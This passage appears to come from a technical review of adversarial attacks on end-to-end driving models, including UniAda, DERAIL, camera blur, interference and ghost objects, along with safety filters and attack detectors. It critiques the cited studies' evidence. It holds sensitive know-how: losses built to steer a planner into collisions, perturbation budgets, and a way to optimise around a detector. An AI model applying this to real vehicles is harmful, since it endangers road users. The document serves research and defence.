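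The adaptive weights helped most when the error in one output lagged behind the other. In a CARLA video of a car stopping behind a black car, the acceleration error for CILRS rose first, so UniAda moved weight to steering. The final steering error was 18.6°, compared with 9.6° under equal weights, with almost the same speed error. On MotionTransformer, by contrast, equal weights produced nearly the full steering error but little acceleration, and in three of the seven videos they made the model slow down. Averaged over the videos, the gains from adaptive weights were statistically significant for every model and output except speed on CILRS. That test compared five repeated runs on the same videos, so it accounts for chance variation in the search but not for differences between roads.

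DeepManeuver is UniAda's closest competitor, but it is a weaker benchmark than that suggests, because its designers built it for patches in a closed-loop simulator and Zhang and colleagues ran it on whole recorded images. On CILRS it still matched the version of UniAda with equal weights, so UniAda's lead there depends on the adaptive weights.

UniAda also did more harm than the attacks that compute a new perturbation for each frame. Those attacks could have used UniAda's perturbation in every frame, so their searches must have stopped well short of the best available result, and UniAda's lead doesn't show that universal perturbations are inherently stronger. Similarly, when Zhang and colleagues attacked the steering of CILRS alone, the steering error was 23.7°, less than the 29.2° from attacking both outputs. They conclude that the two goals complement each other. That may describe how the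 search behaves, but a perfect search for steering alone would have produced at least as large an error as attacking both.

### Limits of the evidence

The videos have between 15 and 66 frames, so the longest would last 3.3 seconds at 20 frames per second. Zhang and colleagues computed a separate perturbation for each video and measured its effect on the same frames. They report no test on unseen video. "Universal" therefore means that one pattern works throughout a short clip. To use it as tested, an attacker would need the clip in advance, and the car would then have to see the same frames again.

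In a harder test, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed perturbations from 10,000 images, with a limit of 10 grey levels, and applied them to 50,000 others. Depending on the classifier, the label changed for 78% to 94% of the new images, almost the same rate as for the originals. When they used only 500 images to compute the perturbation, the rate on one classifier fell from 79% to a little over 30%. Frames from one road resemble each other far more than those photographs do, so a UniAda perturbation might still work on the next stretch of the same road. But it might also fit details that appear only in the few dozen frames used to compute it.

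The attack also needs white-box access. Zhang and colleagues found that perturbations computed on CILRS transferred poorly to CILR, even though the two models share most of their design and were trained on the same data. Deng and colleagues had similar results. Their universal perturbations succeeded on at least 99.9% of images for the original model, but on 0.5% to 30% for a different one.

In six of UniAda's seven CARLA videos, the car is stopping for a pedestrian, a red light or another vehicle. Wrong steering hardly matters in a car that has almost stopped, unless the same perturbation also makes it accelerate. This is the best reason to attack both steering and speed, and the pedestrian video is the clearest case, with a speed error of 22.9 km/h on CILRS. But all of UniAda's tests are open-loop, so they cannot show whether the car would have moved off, or whether the perturbation would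 still have worked once the view had changed.

MotionTransformer's small errors are also hard to interpret. Zhang and colleagues altered only its camera images and left the optical flow clean, which they suggest may explain the weak result. If an attacker altered a car's camera feed, the software would normally compute the optical flow from the altered images too.

The results give little evidence about the trade-off between visibility and effect. The largest errors occurred with the smaller budget, but the models, videos and treatment of optical flow also differed. Zhang and colleagues show sample images at several values of ε without giving the driving errors for each, so the paper doesn't show how much harm a third or fourth grey level would add on CILRS.

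They also didn't test whether human observers could see the changes, relying instead on the small ε and their own view of the pictures. It is reasonable to guess that changes at ε = 2 are invisible. This is more doubtful for the 5 levels used on real videos, because the people in Redgrave and Czajka's study, who knew what to look for, noticed changes of 4 levels more often than not.

CILR, CILRS and MotionTransformer predate current planners. *Off the Rails* computed a universal perturbation for each of four newer planners and tested it on the other three. Transfer was close to zero between different architectures and partial between planners of the same family.

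## DERAIL and planners that choose among candidate paths

CILRS computes a steering angle, but the four planners in that transfer test score a set of candidate paths, and the car follows the path with the highest score. *Off the Rails* introduces DERAIL, an attack on these planners meant to give a dangerous candidate the highest score.

### From scores to a path

The planner in *DiffusionDrive* (Liao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) starts from 20 anchor paths, made by grouping similar human paths in the training data. It adds a little noise to each anchor and refines all 20 in two denoising steps, using camera and lidar features. It then gives each refined path a confidence score, and the car takes the path with the highest score without any further check.

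Training treats the anchor closest to the human driver's path as correct and the other 19 as wrong. It adjusts only the closest anchor's shape to match the human path. *DiffusionDriveV2* (2025) reports that this incomplete supervision leaves the planner with poor paths alongside good ones. Normally, the poor paths get low scores, so the car doesn't follow them.

The GTRS planners score far more paths. Li, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Trajectory Scoring for End-to-end Multimodal Planning*, trained a scorer on 16,384 stored paths and randomly left out half of them in each batch, so that it would learn to judge paths it had not seen. In use, it scores 8,192 stored paths plus 100 that a diffusion model generates for the scene.

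*Off the Rails* attacks three versions of GTRS. GTRS-Aug and GTRS-Dense combine a score for resemblance to human driving with learned predictions of collisions, road departures and progress. GTRS-Aug was also trained on rotated camera views. *Off the Rails* describes GTRS-DP as scoring 4,096 stored paths only on their resemblance to human driving. But Li and colleagues describe DP as the part that generates paths, so the GTRS-DP results may not apply to the system they built.

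The paper also treats the candidates as fixed and independent of the image. This is true of stored paths, but generated paths and DiffusionDrive's refined anchors depend on the image, so an attacker can alter some of the candidates as well as change which one the planner chooses.

Newer planners still use this design. *SparseDriveV2* (2026) combines a set of path shapes with a set of speed profiles to get an even denser set of candidates, then scores them in two rounds.

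### Score margins

In an invented example, the top-scoring path slows the car behind a stopped lorry and covers 12 metres. Another path keeps the car at its current speed and covers 30 metres, so the car would hit the lorry. The safe path scores 2.3 and the dangerous one 2.0, a margin of 0.3.

The gradient gives the rate at which this margin changes with each pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose the sizes of all these rates add up to 15. If the margin changes linearly, moving every pixel value by ε in the worst direction reduces it by 15ε. The two paths tie at

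ε = 0.3 / 15 = 0.02, or about 5/255.

At 4/255, the margin shrinks to about 0.06, but the planned path does not change. At 6/255, the plan is 18 metres longer and ends in a collision. If the margin had started at 1.5, the attacker would have needed about 25/255, which is much easier to see.

The appendix to *Off the Rails* derives a more general bound. It assumes that a change of at most ε in the image moves the features by at most L_E · ε, and that a change in the features moves any score by at most L_φ times as much. One score can fall while the other rises, so a margin m can close only if

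ε ≥ m / (2 · L_φ · L_E).

The formula gives a budget below which no switch is possible, although the paper presents it as a budget sufficient to switch the path. L_E and L_φ are upper limits on how far the features and scores can move, and an attacker may not be able to move them that far. If 2 · L_φ · L_E were 1,500 in the example, the bound would rule out a switch only below 0.05/255, about a hundredth of the budget the attack needs.

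The researchers also derive a bound for diffusion planners that can grow exponentially with the number of denoising steps. This too is an upper limit, so it doesn't show that the damage grows that way. They report no measured margins for any planner, and their claim that the margins are small rests mainly on the attack's success. They argue that a dense set of paths makes small margins more likely. But a tiny margin between two nearly identical safe paths is harmless, and GTRS-Dense, which has the most candidates in their tests, resisted the attack best.

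### What DERAIL optimises

Taking the top-scoring path blocks the gradient, so DERAIL replaces the choice with a weighted average of all the candidates, known as a softmax relaxation:

τ̂ = Σᵥ pᵥ τᵥ, with pᵥ = exp(βℓᵥ) / Σⱼ exp(βℓⱼ).

Here τᵥ is a candidate path and ℓᵥ is its score. In the lorry example with β = 1, the safe path gets 57% of the weight and the dangerous one 43%, so the average path is 19.7 metres long. With β = 10, the weights are 95% and 5%, and the average is 12.9 metres. In both cases, the average changes smoothly with the scores, which gives PGD a gradient to follow. The attack uses the average only to compute the perturbation, but the planner under test still takes the highest-scoring path.

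The average of the candidate paths can be misleading. If one candidate passes an obstacle on the left and another on the right, their average may run through it. For the GTRS planners, the average also uses only the resemblance scores, while GTRS-Aug and GTRS-Dense include the safety predictions when they make their final choice.

DERAIL applies three losses to the average path. Write xₜ for the forward position of waypoint t, yₜ for its sideways position and Δₜ for the distance to the next waypoint, with T waypoints in all:

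L_forward = (1/T) Σ xₜ − γ Σ |yₜ|

L_drift = (1/T) Σ |yₜ| + μ · max |yₜ|

L_brake = −(1/(T−1)) Σ Δₜ + λ Σ (Δₜ − Δₜ₋₁)²

The attack maximises a weighted sum of the three losses. L_forward rewards driving far ahead without swerving, so the car is likely to hit whatever is in front of it. L_drift pushes the path towards the road edge or the wrong lane. L_brake rewards short, uneven steps, which mean harsh braking. The losses don't use the positions of other vehicles, so the attacker needs no labelled data, but the attack also doesn't account for whether there is anything ahead to hit.

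The losses partly work against each other, since the forward loss rewards long steps and a straight path. The researchers therefore removed each loss in turn. Without the forward loss, the collision rate of GTRS-Dense fell from 48.7% to 17.7%. Without the drift loss, DiffusionDrive left the road in 3.8% of scenes instead of 40.5%. But removing the braking loss increased collisions on three of the four planners. The researchers prefer the full combination because it causes several kinds of failure, but an attacker who only wanted collisions would usually do better without the braking loss.

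### Four attacks with the same budget

The main test uses half of the 136 recorded drives in a NAVSIM test set. For each scene, the attacker computes a new perturbation for the front camera at ε = 8/255, in 20 PGD steps of 2/255, and leaves the two side cameras unchanged.

*Off the Rails* compares DERAIL with three other attacks. Untargeted PGD increases the planner's training loss, so it needs the human driver's future path and other labels. The encoder attack pushes the image features away from their clean values. *Diffusion Policy Attacker* (Chen, Xue and Chen, 2024) introduced the third, DP-Attacker, for diffusion models that control robot arms.

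Working back through a full denoising chain is slow, so DP-Attacker targets one denoising step at a time. It takes a good action τ, adds known noise n and looks for an image perturbation that makes the network g predict that noise badly:

maximise ‖ g(τ + n, k, x + δ) − n ‖² over δ, averaged over the noise and the denoising step k.

The table shows how far each attack reduced the average planning score, with the collision rates for DERAIL in the last column.

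| Planner | Untargeted PGD | Encoder attack | DP-Attacker | DERAIL | Collisions, clean and under DERAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 16% | none | 34% | 60% | 1.0%, 38.4% |
| GTRS-DP | 46% | 20% | 24% | 80% | 11.3%, 50.7% |
| GTRS-Aug | 45% | 23% | 45% | 73% | 9.5%, 45.0% |
| GTRS-Dense | 17% | 19% | 16% | 40% | 7.9%, 25.8% |

All the attacks had the same ε, so the differences in their effects come mainly from their objectives. A planner can make large errors in its features or its noise predictions and still give a safe path the highest score. GTRS-Dense is the clearest example. The other three attacks reduced its score by 16% to 19% but left its collision rate between 5.7% and 8.0%, while DERAIL more than tripled the collision rate. This agrees with the earlier finding for UniAD that noise aimed at the plan harms the plan most.

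On two drives, the researchers also compared the direction of each attack's gradient with that of a separate collision loss. A similarity of 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation. DERAIL averaged 0.35 and 0.50, and DP-Attacker was slightly below zero on both drives. This supports their explanation, although a loss that rewards driving forward was likely to resemble one that rewards hitting the car in front anyway.

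DP-Attacker also has a targeted version, which pushes the robot towards a chosen bad action. When Chen and colleagues tested both versions on a robot lifting an object, the untargeted attack reduced the success rate from 100% to 62%, and the targeted one reduced it to between 0% and 2%. *Off the Rails* compares DERAIL only with the untargeted version. A targeted DP-Attacker that aimed for "keep driving straight" might have come much closer to DERAIL's results. That would still support the view that an attack's objective determines its effect, but it would make DERAIL's particular losses look less distinctive.

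The encoder attack failed completely on DiffusionDrive. The paper suggests that the short denoising chain leaves enough margin to absorb damaged features, but the attack may also have lacked a random start. Maximising the distance from the clean features calls for one, and the paper describes one only for DP-Attacker. However, the encoder attack had some effect on all three GTRS planners, so a missing random start probably isn't the whole explanation.

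The published version of DiffusionDrive also uses lidar, which DERAIL does not attack. If the DERAIL tests used that version, clean lidar data did little to protect it. DiffusionDrive also relies on its side cameras. In a smaller test, its score fell by about 50% when one side camera was attacked and by 58% when the front camera was attacked. The GTRS planners' scores fell by 7% to 19% in the side-camera attacks and by 47% to 74% in the front-camera attacks.

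### How much the budget matters

*Off the Rails* also attacks GTRS-Aug at five budgets, which gives direct evidence on the trade-off between visibility and effect. The paper reports no clean result for this test, but the right baseline is almost certainly 11.4%, GTRS-Aug's clean collision rate in the tests of individual losses and of transfer. The collision rates in all three tests are consistent with a set of 79 scenes, while the 9.5% in the table above comes from a larger set.

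| Budget | Collision rate | Rise per extra grey level | Off-road rate | Planning score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 11.4% | – | 0% | 0.84 |
| 2/255 | 30.4% | 9.5 points | 25.3% | 0.48 |
| 4/255 | 44.9% | 7.3 points | 39.2% | 0.31 |
| 8/255 | 50.6% | 1.4 points | 43.0% | 0.25 |
| 16/255 | 54.4% | 0.5 points | 45.6% | 0.23 |
| 32/255 | 54.4% | 0 points | 46.8% | 0.22 |

A perturbation budget of 4/255 produces 78% of the total rise in collisions, and raising it from 8/255 to 32/255 adds only three colliding scenes out of 79. Redgrave and Czajka's participants noticed most perturbations at 4/255, so larger budgets make the attack much more visible but add little harm. At 2/255, where a perturbation is harder to see, the collision rate already almost triples.

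The plateau occurs partly because once a dangerous path has the highest score, increasing its lead doesn't change the plan. Some scenes may also have nothing within reach to hit, and a path that collides counts as one collision however reckless it is.

But DERAIL exceeded 54.4% when it ran 50 PGD steps instead of 20, reaching a collision rate of 60.8% at only 8/255. The plateau therefore comes partly from the search settings. Each step moves a pixel value by 2 levels, so a change of 32 levels takes 16 steps in the same direction. The search stops after 20 steps and probably leaves much of the largest budget unused. A longer search might show further gains at 16 or 32/255, and might also raise the results at 2 and 4/255.

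### Fixed perturbations and patches

Computing a perturbation takes one to two seconds, during which a camera at 20 frames per second records 20 to 40 more images. On the study's hardware, DERAIL's per-image version is therefore too slow to use on a moving car. A universal perturbation avoids this delay. It reduced DiffusionDrive's score by 42%, compared with 58% for per-image perturbations on the same drives. For GTRS-Dense, the reductions were 28% and 47%.

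On GTRS-DP, the universal perturbation did slightly better than the per-image ones, with a fall of 76% compared with 74%. The paper suggests that this planner has a weakness common to many frames. That may be so, but the result also means that the per-image search did not find the strongest perturbations, as in the UniAda comparison. The researchers also used a simplified version of GTRS-DP when computing its perturbations, to save memory.

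The patch version has no ε. The researchers optimise one square pattern for each recorded drive and digitally place it on a nearby vehicle in the images, where it takes up half the vehicle's width and height. They vary its angle and size during the optimisation so that the patch doesn't depend on one exact view.

| Planner | Collisions, clean | With a random patch | With a DERAIL patch |
|---|---|---|---|
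| DiffusionDrive | 1.3% | 2.2% | 13.6% |
| GTRS-DP | 9.3% | 9.2% | 10.7% |
| GTRS-Aug | 2.6% | 2.6% | 9.1% |
| GTRS-Dense | 0.7% | 0.7% | 2.9% |

The patch increased DiffusionDrive's collisions about tenfold, but the faint perturbation raised the collision rate to 38.4%. The scenes differ somewhat because the patch test requires a nearby vehicle. The comparison is still striking because the patch can use any colour, while the perturbation can change each pixel value by at most 8 levels. The patch covers a small part of the image and has to work throughout a drive, whereas the perturbation covers the whole front view and is fitted to a single scene.

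GTRS-Aug had resisted the patch best on a single drive, but over all the drives it lost 7.4% of its score, more than either of the other GTRS planners. The single drive was a poor guide because it had only about 12 usable scenes. The full test measures each patch on the same scenes used to optimise it, so it doesn't show that a patch would work on a new road. The optimisation also doesn't constrain the pattern to look ordinary. A driver behind the vehicle would almost certainly notice it, but might take it for an odd advertisement.

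### What counts as a successful attack

*Off the Rails* reports that DERAIL's digital attack succeeds 100% of the time on every planner. But the paper counts any fall in the planning score as a success, apparently averaged over a whole drive, so a fall of 0.001 counts as much as a crash. The collision rates are much more informative. By the paper's measure, random patches succeeded on 42% to 55% of drives and DERAIL patches on 51% to 69%. On GTRS-Aug, the difference was only three percentage points, even though the DERAIL patch caused far more collisions. Against DiffusionDrive, the encoder attack counted as a success on 44% of drives, even though the average score rose slightly.

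The results still describe planned collisions. The simulator in *NAVSIM* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2024) commits the car to one plan for several seconds. A real car would replan many times in that period, so the attacker would have to keep a dangerous path ranked first in frame after frame. The vehicle in the car's way might also move, and small errors could compound as the car drives. The true effect could therefore be larger or smaller than the one measured in NAVSIM.

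The attacker also needs the planner's weights. Even within the GTRS family, a perturbation computed on one planner had only small effects on the other. A universal perturbation computed on GTRS-DP reduced the score of GTRS-Dense from 0.86 to 0.78 and raised its collision rate from 6.3% to 10.1%, which is three more scenes out of 79. One computed on GTRS-Dense reduced the score of GTRS-DP from 0.87 to 0.81. The researchers attribute this transfer to a shared image network and shared image processing. DiffusionDrive has a different network and input size, which they give as the main reason for its near-zero transfer.

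The evidence on visibility is even weaker. The paper bases its claim that the digital perturbations are imperceptible on example images that look nearly identical to the originals. It reports no viewer ratings, SSIM scores or LPIPS scores.

### Checking the path before the car follows it

The researchers tried three ways of cleaning the images: smoothing, added noise and random colour changes. Smoothing helped DiffusionDrive most, reducing the fall in its score from 58% to 33%. None of the three helped the GTRS planners much, and noise made the result for GTRS-Dense slightly worse. The paper gives no scores for unattacked images processed the same way, so some of the remaining loss may come from the processing itself.

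*Off the Rails* also proposes, but doesn't test, a safety filter that would check the chosen path against fixed geometric rules before the car follows it. The attack succeeds by changing a learned score, which fixed rules don't use, but the filter would still need obstacle positions. GTRS-Aug and GTRS-Dense already predict collisions for each candidate path using features from the attacked image, and DERAIL still caused collisions in 45.0% and 25.8% of scenes, respectively. A geometric check that gets obstacle positions from the same camera could fail for the same reason.

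Patiño Idarraga, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards*, tested a filter of this general kind on a newer version of TransFuser. It checks the final steering and speed commands instead of the path. Five rules cover obstacles on the planned path, the speed limit, red lights, pedestrians and steering too sharply for the speed. Several of the rules use the highest speed from which the car can still stop within a distance d at a deceleration a:

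v = √(2 · a · d).

A car that decelerates at 6 m/s² can stop within 20 metres from a speed of up to 15.5 m/s, or 56 km/h. If a command breaks a rule, the filter replaces it with the nearest command that satisfies all the rules. In simulated driving, the filter increased the success rate by 15% and reduced safety-critical collisions by up to 53%, with no loss in driving score.

Those tests used rare and unfamiliar traffic situations, not perturbed images. The filter reads object detections, a map of the scene and the planned path from the network it supervises, so a camera attack could corrupt all three. It also uses radar, which can detect a solid object that the camera misses. That should help against DERAIL's forward loss, because the dangerous path leads straight into something radar can detect.

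The filter would probably help less against the drift loss, because none of its five rules directly checks whether the car is leaving the road. It also narrows the area it checks when the planned path swerves for some time. This assumes that the planner is avoiding an obstacle, but an attack could also cause the swerve.

Most safety filters try to change the plan as little as possible. *PC-Diffuser* (2026), a filter for diffusion planners, keeps the corrected path close to the intended one because filters that react at each control step can make the car needlessly cautious. This is sensible when the planner is usually right, but if an attacker has chosen the path, the car will follow the attacker's plan as far as the filter allows.

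Other designs replace a rejected path. *Mosaic* (2026) checks the plans of a learned planner and a rule-based one, and makes an emergency stop if both fail. *AutoAgent0* (2026) also brakes when it finds no acceptable path, but notes that braking doesn't carry the same assurance as a path that passed the check. An attacker who could make every path fail would stop the car instead of steering it into something. Stopping is usually less dangerous, but not in fast traffic with another vehicle close behind.

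## Blur, interference and ghost objects in closed-loop driving

In a closed loop, unlike in NAVSIM, the model keeps replanning as the car moves. The next plan may correct an error or have to start from the worse position the error caused.

### How errors grow and how the car corrects them

If an attack leaves a car heading 1° to the left of the road's direction and the model does not correct the error, a car travelling at 15 m/s (54 km/h) moves sideways at 15 × sin 1° = 0.26 m/s. It drifts 0.79 metres in three seconds, enough to touch the lane line in the highway scenarios that Sato and colleagues used for their road patch. If the attack instead makes the heading error grow by 1° every second, the drift grows with the square of the time, reaching 1.2 metres after three seconds and 4.7 metres after six.

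A model that still locates the lane correctly will steer against the error an attack adds. Suppose the model always aims for a point on the centre line 15 metres ahead, and the attack adds 1° to the left. As the car drifts left, the model steers further right, until its correction cancels the error at an offset of 15 × tan 1° = 0.26 metres. The car stays at that offset for as long as the attack lasts. The same 1° error can therefore cause a small, fixed offset or a growing one, depending on whether the attack also corrupts the model's estimate of where the lane is.

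Conventional code around the model can also correct its errors. In *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning*, Wong, Li and colleagues (2025) placed patches in the CARLA simulator to attack three driving agents, TCP, NEAT and Rails. The attacker knew the weights of each agent's model but not the surrounding code. Patches designed to stop the car worked on all three agents. A patch designed to steer TCP into the opposite lane turned the model's predicted path left, but the car drove straight on. When the predicted path points too far from the next GPS route point, a fixed rule makes TCP steer towards the route point instead.

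With the GPS rule switched off, the patch made TCP leave its lane. NEAT resisted the patch even without its rules, probably because of the controller that turns its path into steering. Wong and colleagues calculate that the GPS rules alone make steering attacks on TCP impossible in at least 30% of locations in the simulated town. The rule checks direction but not speed, which may be why the stopping attacks still worked. The rule would also be less reliable on a real street, where GPS positions can be off by several metres.

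For braking, the timing of an attack can matter more than the number of frames it alters. Suppose a car at 15 m/s is 25 metres from a stationary obstacle and can brake at 6 m/s². It needs 18.75 metres to stop. If an attack suppresses braking for the first second, the car covers 15 metres at full speed and hits the obstacle at about 10 m/s. If the attack suppresses braking only in every 11th frame, the average deceleration falls to 5.5 m/s² and the car stops within 21 metres. If it suppresses braking in every 4th frame, the car needs the full 25 metres to stop.

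Tennessee Tech's *Cyber Attack to Machine Learning Model* describes attack software that monitors how well it can currently compute perturbations and attacks or waits accordingly. The researchers tested it in simulation and on a small indoor drone.

*From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (2026) measured delayed braking in CARLA, though the attack used false data shared between cars with lidar, not altered camera images. The attack shifted the apparent position of a stopped vehicle out of the lane. The approaching car braked late in four of ten drives, when the time left before a collision had fallen from 2.6 seconds to under 1.5. In the worst case, it was still travelling at 22 km/h with a tenth of a second left.

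### Three attacks on one route

Sahu and colleagues tested TransFuser and InterFuser in CARLA on a single 1,130-metre route with dense traffic. Like TransFuser, InterFuser combines cameras with lidar. It predicts a path, a map of nearby objects, and the traffic rules that apply, and a hand-designed safety controller uses these predictions to set the steering, throttle and brake. The attacks altered only the camera images.

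The first attack blurs the picture, imitating the effect of sound waves on the motion sensors that stabilise a camera's image. The second adds coloured strips, imitating electromagnetic interference between the camera's sensor and its processor. The third adds ghost objects, faint traces of things from other images, and changes no pixel value by more than ε. Its designers meant it to flood object detectors with false detections. The researchers simulated all three effects in software, so the results don't show how easily anyone could produce them in a real camera.

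Each attack ran at every simulation step, every 4th step or every 11th, which at 20 steps a second alters 20, 5 or about 1.8 frames per second. The driving score is again the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty factor for each infraction. Without an attack, TransFuser scored 100 and InterFuser 74.2. With ghost objects at ε = 8 in every frame, TransFuser finished the route but hit five vehicles and ran a red light, which gives a score of 100 × 0.6⁵ × 0.7 = 5.4.

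| Attack | TransFuser: every step | Every 4th | Every 11th | InterFuser: every step | Every 4th | Every 11th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blur | 0.13 | 18 | 36 | 1.5 | 26.1 | 70 |
| Ghost objects, ε = 4 | 23.4 | 1.1 | 60 | 70 | 70 | 42 |
| Ghost objects, ε = 8 | 5.4 | 21.6 | 60 | 50 | 35 | 42 |
| Interference, low | 13.0 | 13.0 | 60 | 70 | 100 | 60 |
| Interference, medium | 69.9 | 100 | 21.6 | 100 | 42 | 70 |
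| Interference, high | 0.26 | 100 | 21.6 | 60 | 12.6 | 100 |

Continuous blur had the clearest effect. TransFuser collided 11 times and ran three red lights before getting stuck 65% of the way along the route. Its average distance from the lane centre rose from 0.23 to 1.47 metres. With blur at every 4th or 11th step, that distance was no greater than normal, probably because the clean frames in between let the model correct its steering. But the car still collided three times when blur was applied at every 4th step and twice when it was applied at every 11th.

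Sahu and colleagues note that people would notice the blur more easily than the other attacks, but they report no viewer ratings or similarity scores for any attack. Someone reviewing the recording might mistake the blur for a camera fault.

TransFuser scored 0.26 under severe interference at every step, almost as low as under continuous blur. In the interference test, however, the car moved three metres and got stuck without any recorded infractions.

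### Checking the conclusions against the scores

Blur did more harm to both models than interference or ghost objects when the attack altered every frame. Sahu and colleagues conclude that this was consistently so, but their results include exceptions when the attack was less frequent. At every 4th step, ghost objects at ε = 4 and low interference each did more harm to TransFuser than blur did. At every 11th step, medium and high interference did more harm than blur to TransFuser, and ghost objects did more harm than blur to InterFuser. The researchers also conclude that more frequent blur lowers the score, which holds for both models.

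They also conclude that ghost objects become more effective as ε increases. Three of the six comparisons support this and two are ties. In the sixth, with ghost objects at every 4th step, the smaller budget did far more harm: TransFuser scored 1.1 at ε = 4 and 21.6 at ε = 8. Over all the ghost-object drives, the two models together had 12 collisions and ran three red lights at each budget.

InterFuser beat its unattacked score of 74.2 in three attacked drives, all with interference, and scored 100 in each. In the unattacked drive, the car committed no infractions but drove slowly, made unnecessary stops and ran out of time. It finished the route in 16 of the 18 attacked drives. The attacks may have removed some of the unnecessary stops, or the unattacked drive may have been unusually slow. The score of 74.2 is a poor baseline until someone repeats the unattacked drive, which would help to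 distinguish between these explanations.

The results better support the claim that InterFuser is less vulnerable, which Sahu and colleagues attribute to its safety controller. Over the 18 attacked drives, InterFuser averaged 57 points and TransFuser 35. InterFuser had 13 collisions to TransFuser's 51, but ran 12 red lights to TransFuser's four. Lidar can still locate a vehicle when the camera images are corrupted, but it cannot detect the colour of a traffic light. That may explain why the safety controller was better at preventing collisions than red-light violations. Lidar alone does not explain the difference between the models, because TransFuser has it too.

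### What one route can show

The scores match whole numbers of infractions, so each one probably comes from a single drive. Sahu and colleagues acknowledge that CARLA has some randomness and that a slight change in one action can alter the traffic for the rest of the drive. If an attack causes an average of three vehicle collisions per drive, with random variation between drives, about 20% of drives will have at most one collision and score 60 or more, and about 18% will have at least five and score 7.8 or less. Two drives under the same attack could therefore differ by more than 50 points.

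One drive per budget can't show how an attack's effect varies with its visibility. If ε = 4 caused an average of three collisions per drive and ε = 8 caused five, researchers would need about 16 drives at each budget for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. They would also need more than one route, because a ghost object may matter only where it covers something important, such as a traffic light.

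A single drive can still show that a severe failure is possible. Continuous blur produced one in both models, and the loss of lane position makes chance an unlikely explanation. The claim that fewer than two altered frames a second can cause dangerous driving is less certain. TransFuser had at least one collision in all six drives with an attack at every 11th step. If half of its clean drives also included a collision, six out of six would happen by chance once in 64 times. If 80% did, it would happen 26% of the time, and a single collision-free drive is not enough to rule out a rate that high. A comparison with random noise of the same size would show whether the ghost objects do more harm than the noise.

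### Computing an attack in real time

Blur and interference need no calculation for each frame, but an attack based on the current image has to be calculated before the next image arrives. Huang, Ellis and Belguith (2025) tested FGSM and SimBA in *Multi-Scenario Simulation of Machine Learning Based Vision Attacks in CARLA*. SimBA is a black-box method that makes small random changes to the image and keeps those that lower the model's probability for the correct answer. The attacks raised the collision rate from 12% to over 60% in city driving and from 3% to over 95% on a motorway.

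Even the most efficient attack took about three seconds or more per image, at least 60 times the researchers' limit of 50 milliseconds. In three seconds, a car at 15 m/s travels 45 metres and a camera at 20 frames per second records 60 more images. A simulator can pause the traffic until the attack finishes, so a high collision rate in simulation doesn't show that the attack could run fast enough to work on a real car.

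Huang and colleagues describe the target as the vehicle's camera sensors and do not call it an end-to-end model. SimBA relies on output probabilities, which an object detector provides but a steering model usually doesn't. The target was therefore probably a separate perception model, so the collision rates are weak evidence about end-to-end driving.

Computing time depends heavily on the model and the software. In *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms*, Nguyen, Lee and Husain (2026) ran attacks on the computer of a small robot car that steers by camera. FGSM increased the processing time per frame by 24%, while PGD increased it by 3,360% and cut the frame rate by 68.5%. Monitoring software could easily detect the slowdown from PGD even if the images looked normal.

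The images in that experiment probably did not look normal, because the budget was 1 on the network's rescaled input, or about 57 grey levels. PGD started from random noise within that budget and took ten steps of 0.01, so it could move each value at most 0.1 from its starting point. Most of its perturbation was therefore noise, so the experiment is better evidence of how much computation PGD needs than of its efficiency.

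Nguyen and colleagues also overwrote the steering output directly. This changed the steering by an average of 0.72 on the car's own scale, compared with 0.42 for PGD, although the effect varied widely. Overwriting added only 2% to the processing time, which supports the earlier point that an attacker with this much access has little need to compute a perturbation.

### Comparing cameras and successive frames

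Sahu and colleagues propose a detector, AD², that takes the left, centre and right camera images from the current and previous steps. A small network reduces each image to 64 numbers. One attention module compares the three cameras, whose views overlap, and another compares the two steps. If a pedestrian appears in only one of two overlapping views, or a wall changes texture within a twentieth of a second, the images are inconsistent. The last layer labels the current images as clean, blurred, ghosted or affected by interference.

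The researchers trained the detector on 11,210 examples from one route and tested it on 4,450 from another. It labelled every example correctly. It has 1.1 million parameters and takes 0.16 milliseconds per example on a workstation graphics card, about 0.3% of a 50-millisecond step.

CyberDet, an existing detector that uses differences between pixel values within an image, reached 98.1% in the same test and caught 99.3% of the ghost-object examples. Comparing cameras and frames may therefore add little against these attacks. AD² also caught attacks that affected both the current and previous images, so it can't rely only on a sudden change between frames. It may simply have learned what the three distortions look like.

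Generic anomaly detection, which needs no examples of attacks, did much worse than AD². Sahu and colleagues tried two versions of a method that learns the typical features of clean images and flags whatever doesn't fit. Both separated blurred images from clean ones perfectly but did no better than chance on ghost objects. One version labelled every clean image as interference and reached 40% accuracy, the same as if it had called everything clean. AD²'s perfect score therefore applies to attacks it has already learned, and it might miss a new kind of faint perturbation.

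The perfect score also does not rule out false alarms. There were none in 1,780 clean examples, but the true rate could still be as high as 0.17% (at 95% confidence), which would mean one false alarm every 30 seconds at 20 frames per second. Engineers could require alarms in two successive frames before the car reacts, but an attack at every 11th step would never trigger two in a row.

### Attackers who know about the detector

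Sahu and colleagues assume that the attacker doesn't know about the detector. An attacker with a copy of it could include it in the optimisation:

maximise D( f(x + δ), f(x) ) − λ · g(x + δ) over δ, subject to |δᵢ| ≤ ε.

Here g is the detector's alarm score, and λ sets how much weight the attacker gives to avoiding an alarm. AD² is a neural network, so the attacker can compute the gradient of g just as they do for f. Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner bypassed ten detection methods in a 2017 paper that Sahu and colleagues cite.

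Sahu and colleagues argue that adapting the attack to avoid detection would be difficult in practice, because the attacker would need very precise sound or electromagnetic signals despite background noise. This argument is convincing for blur and interference, but it doesn't apply to ghost objects, which the attacker adds to the digital image and can control pixel by pixel. A detector can still be useful against an adaptive attacker if the perturbations that avoid an alarm also do less harm to the driving. Testing this would require a closed-loop adaptive attack, which the AD² study doesn't include.

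*From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* reports that its own detector caught the false data in all 22 simulated runs. This is encouraging, but 22 runs are too few to rule out a true detection rate as low as 87%, even for the same kind of attack.

### Cleaning the images

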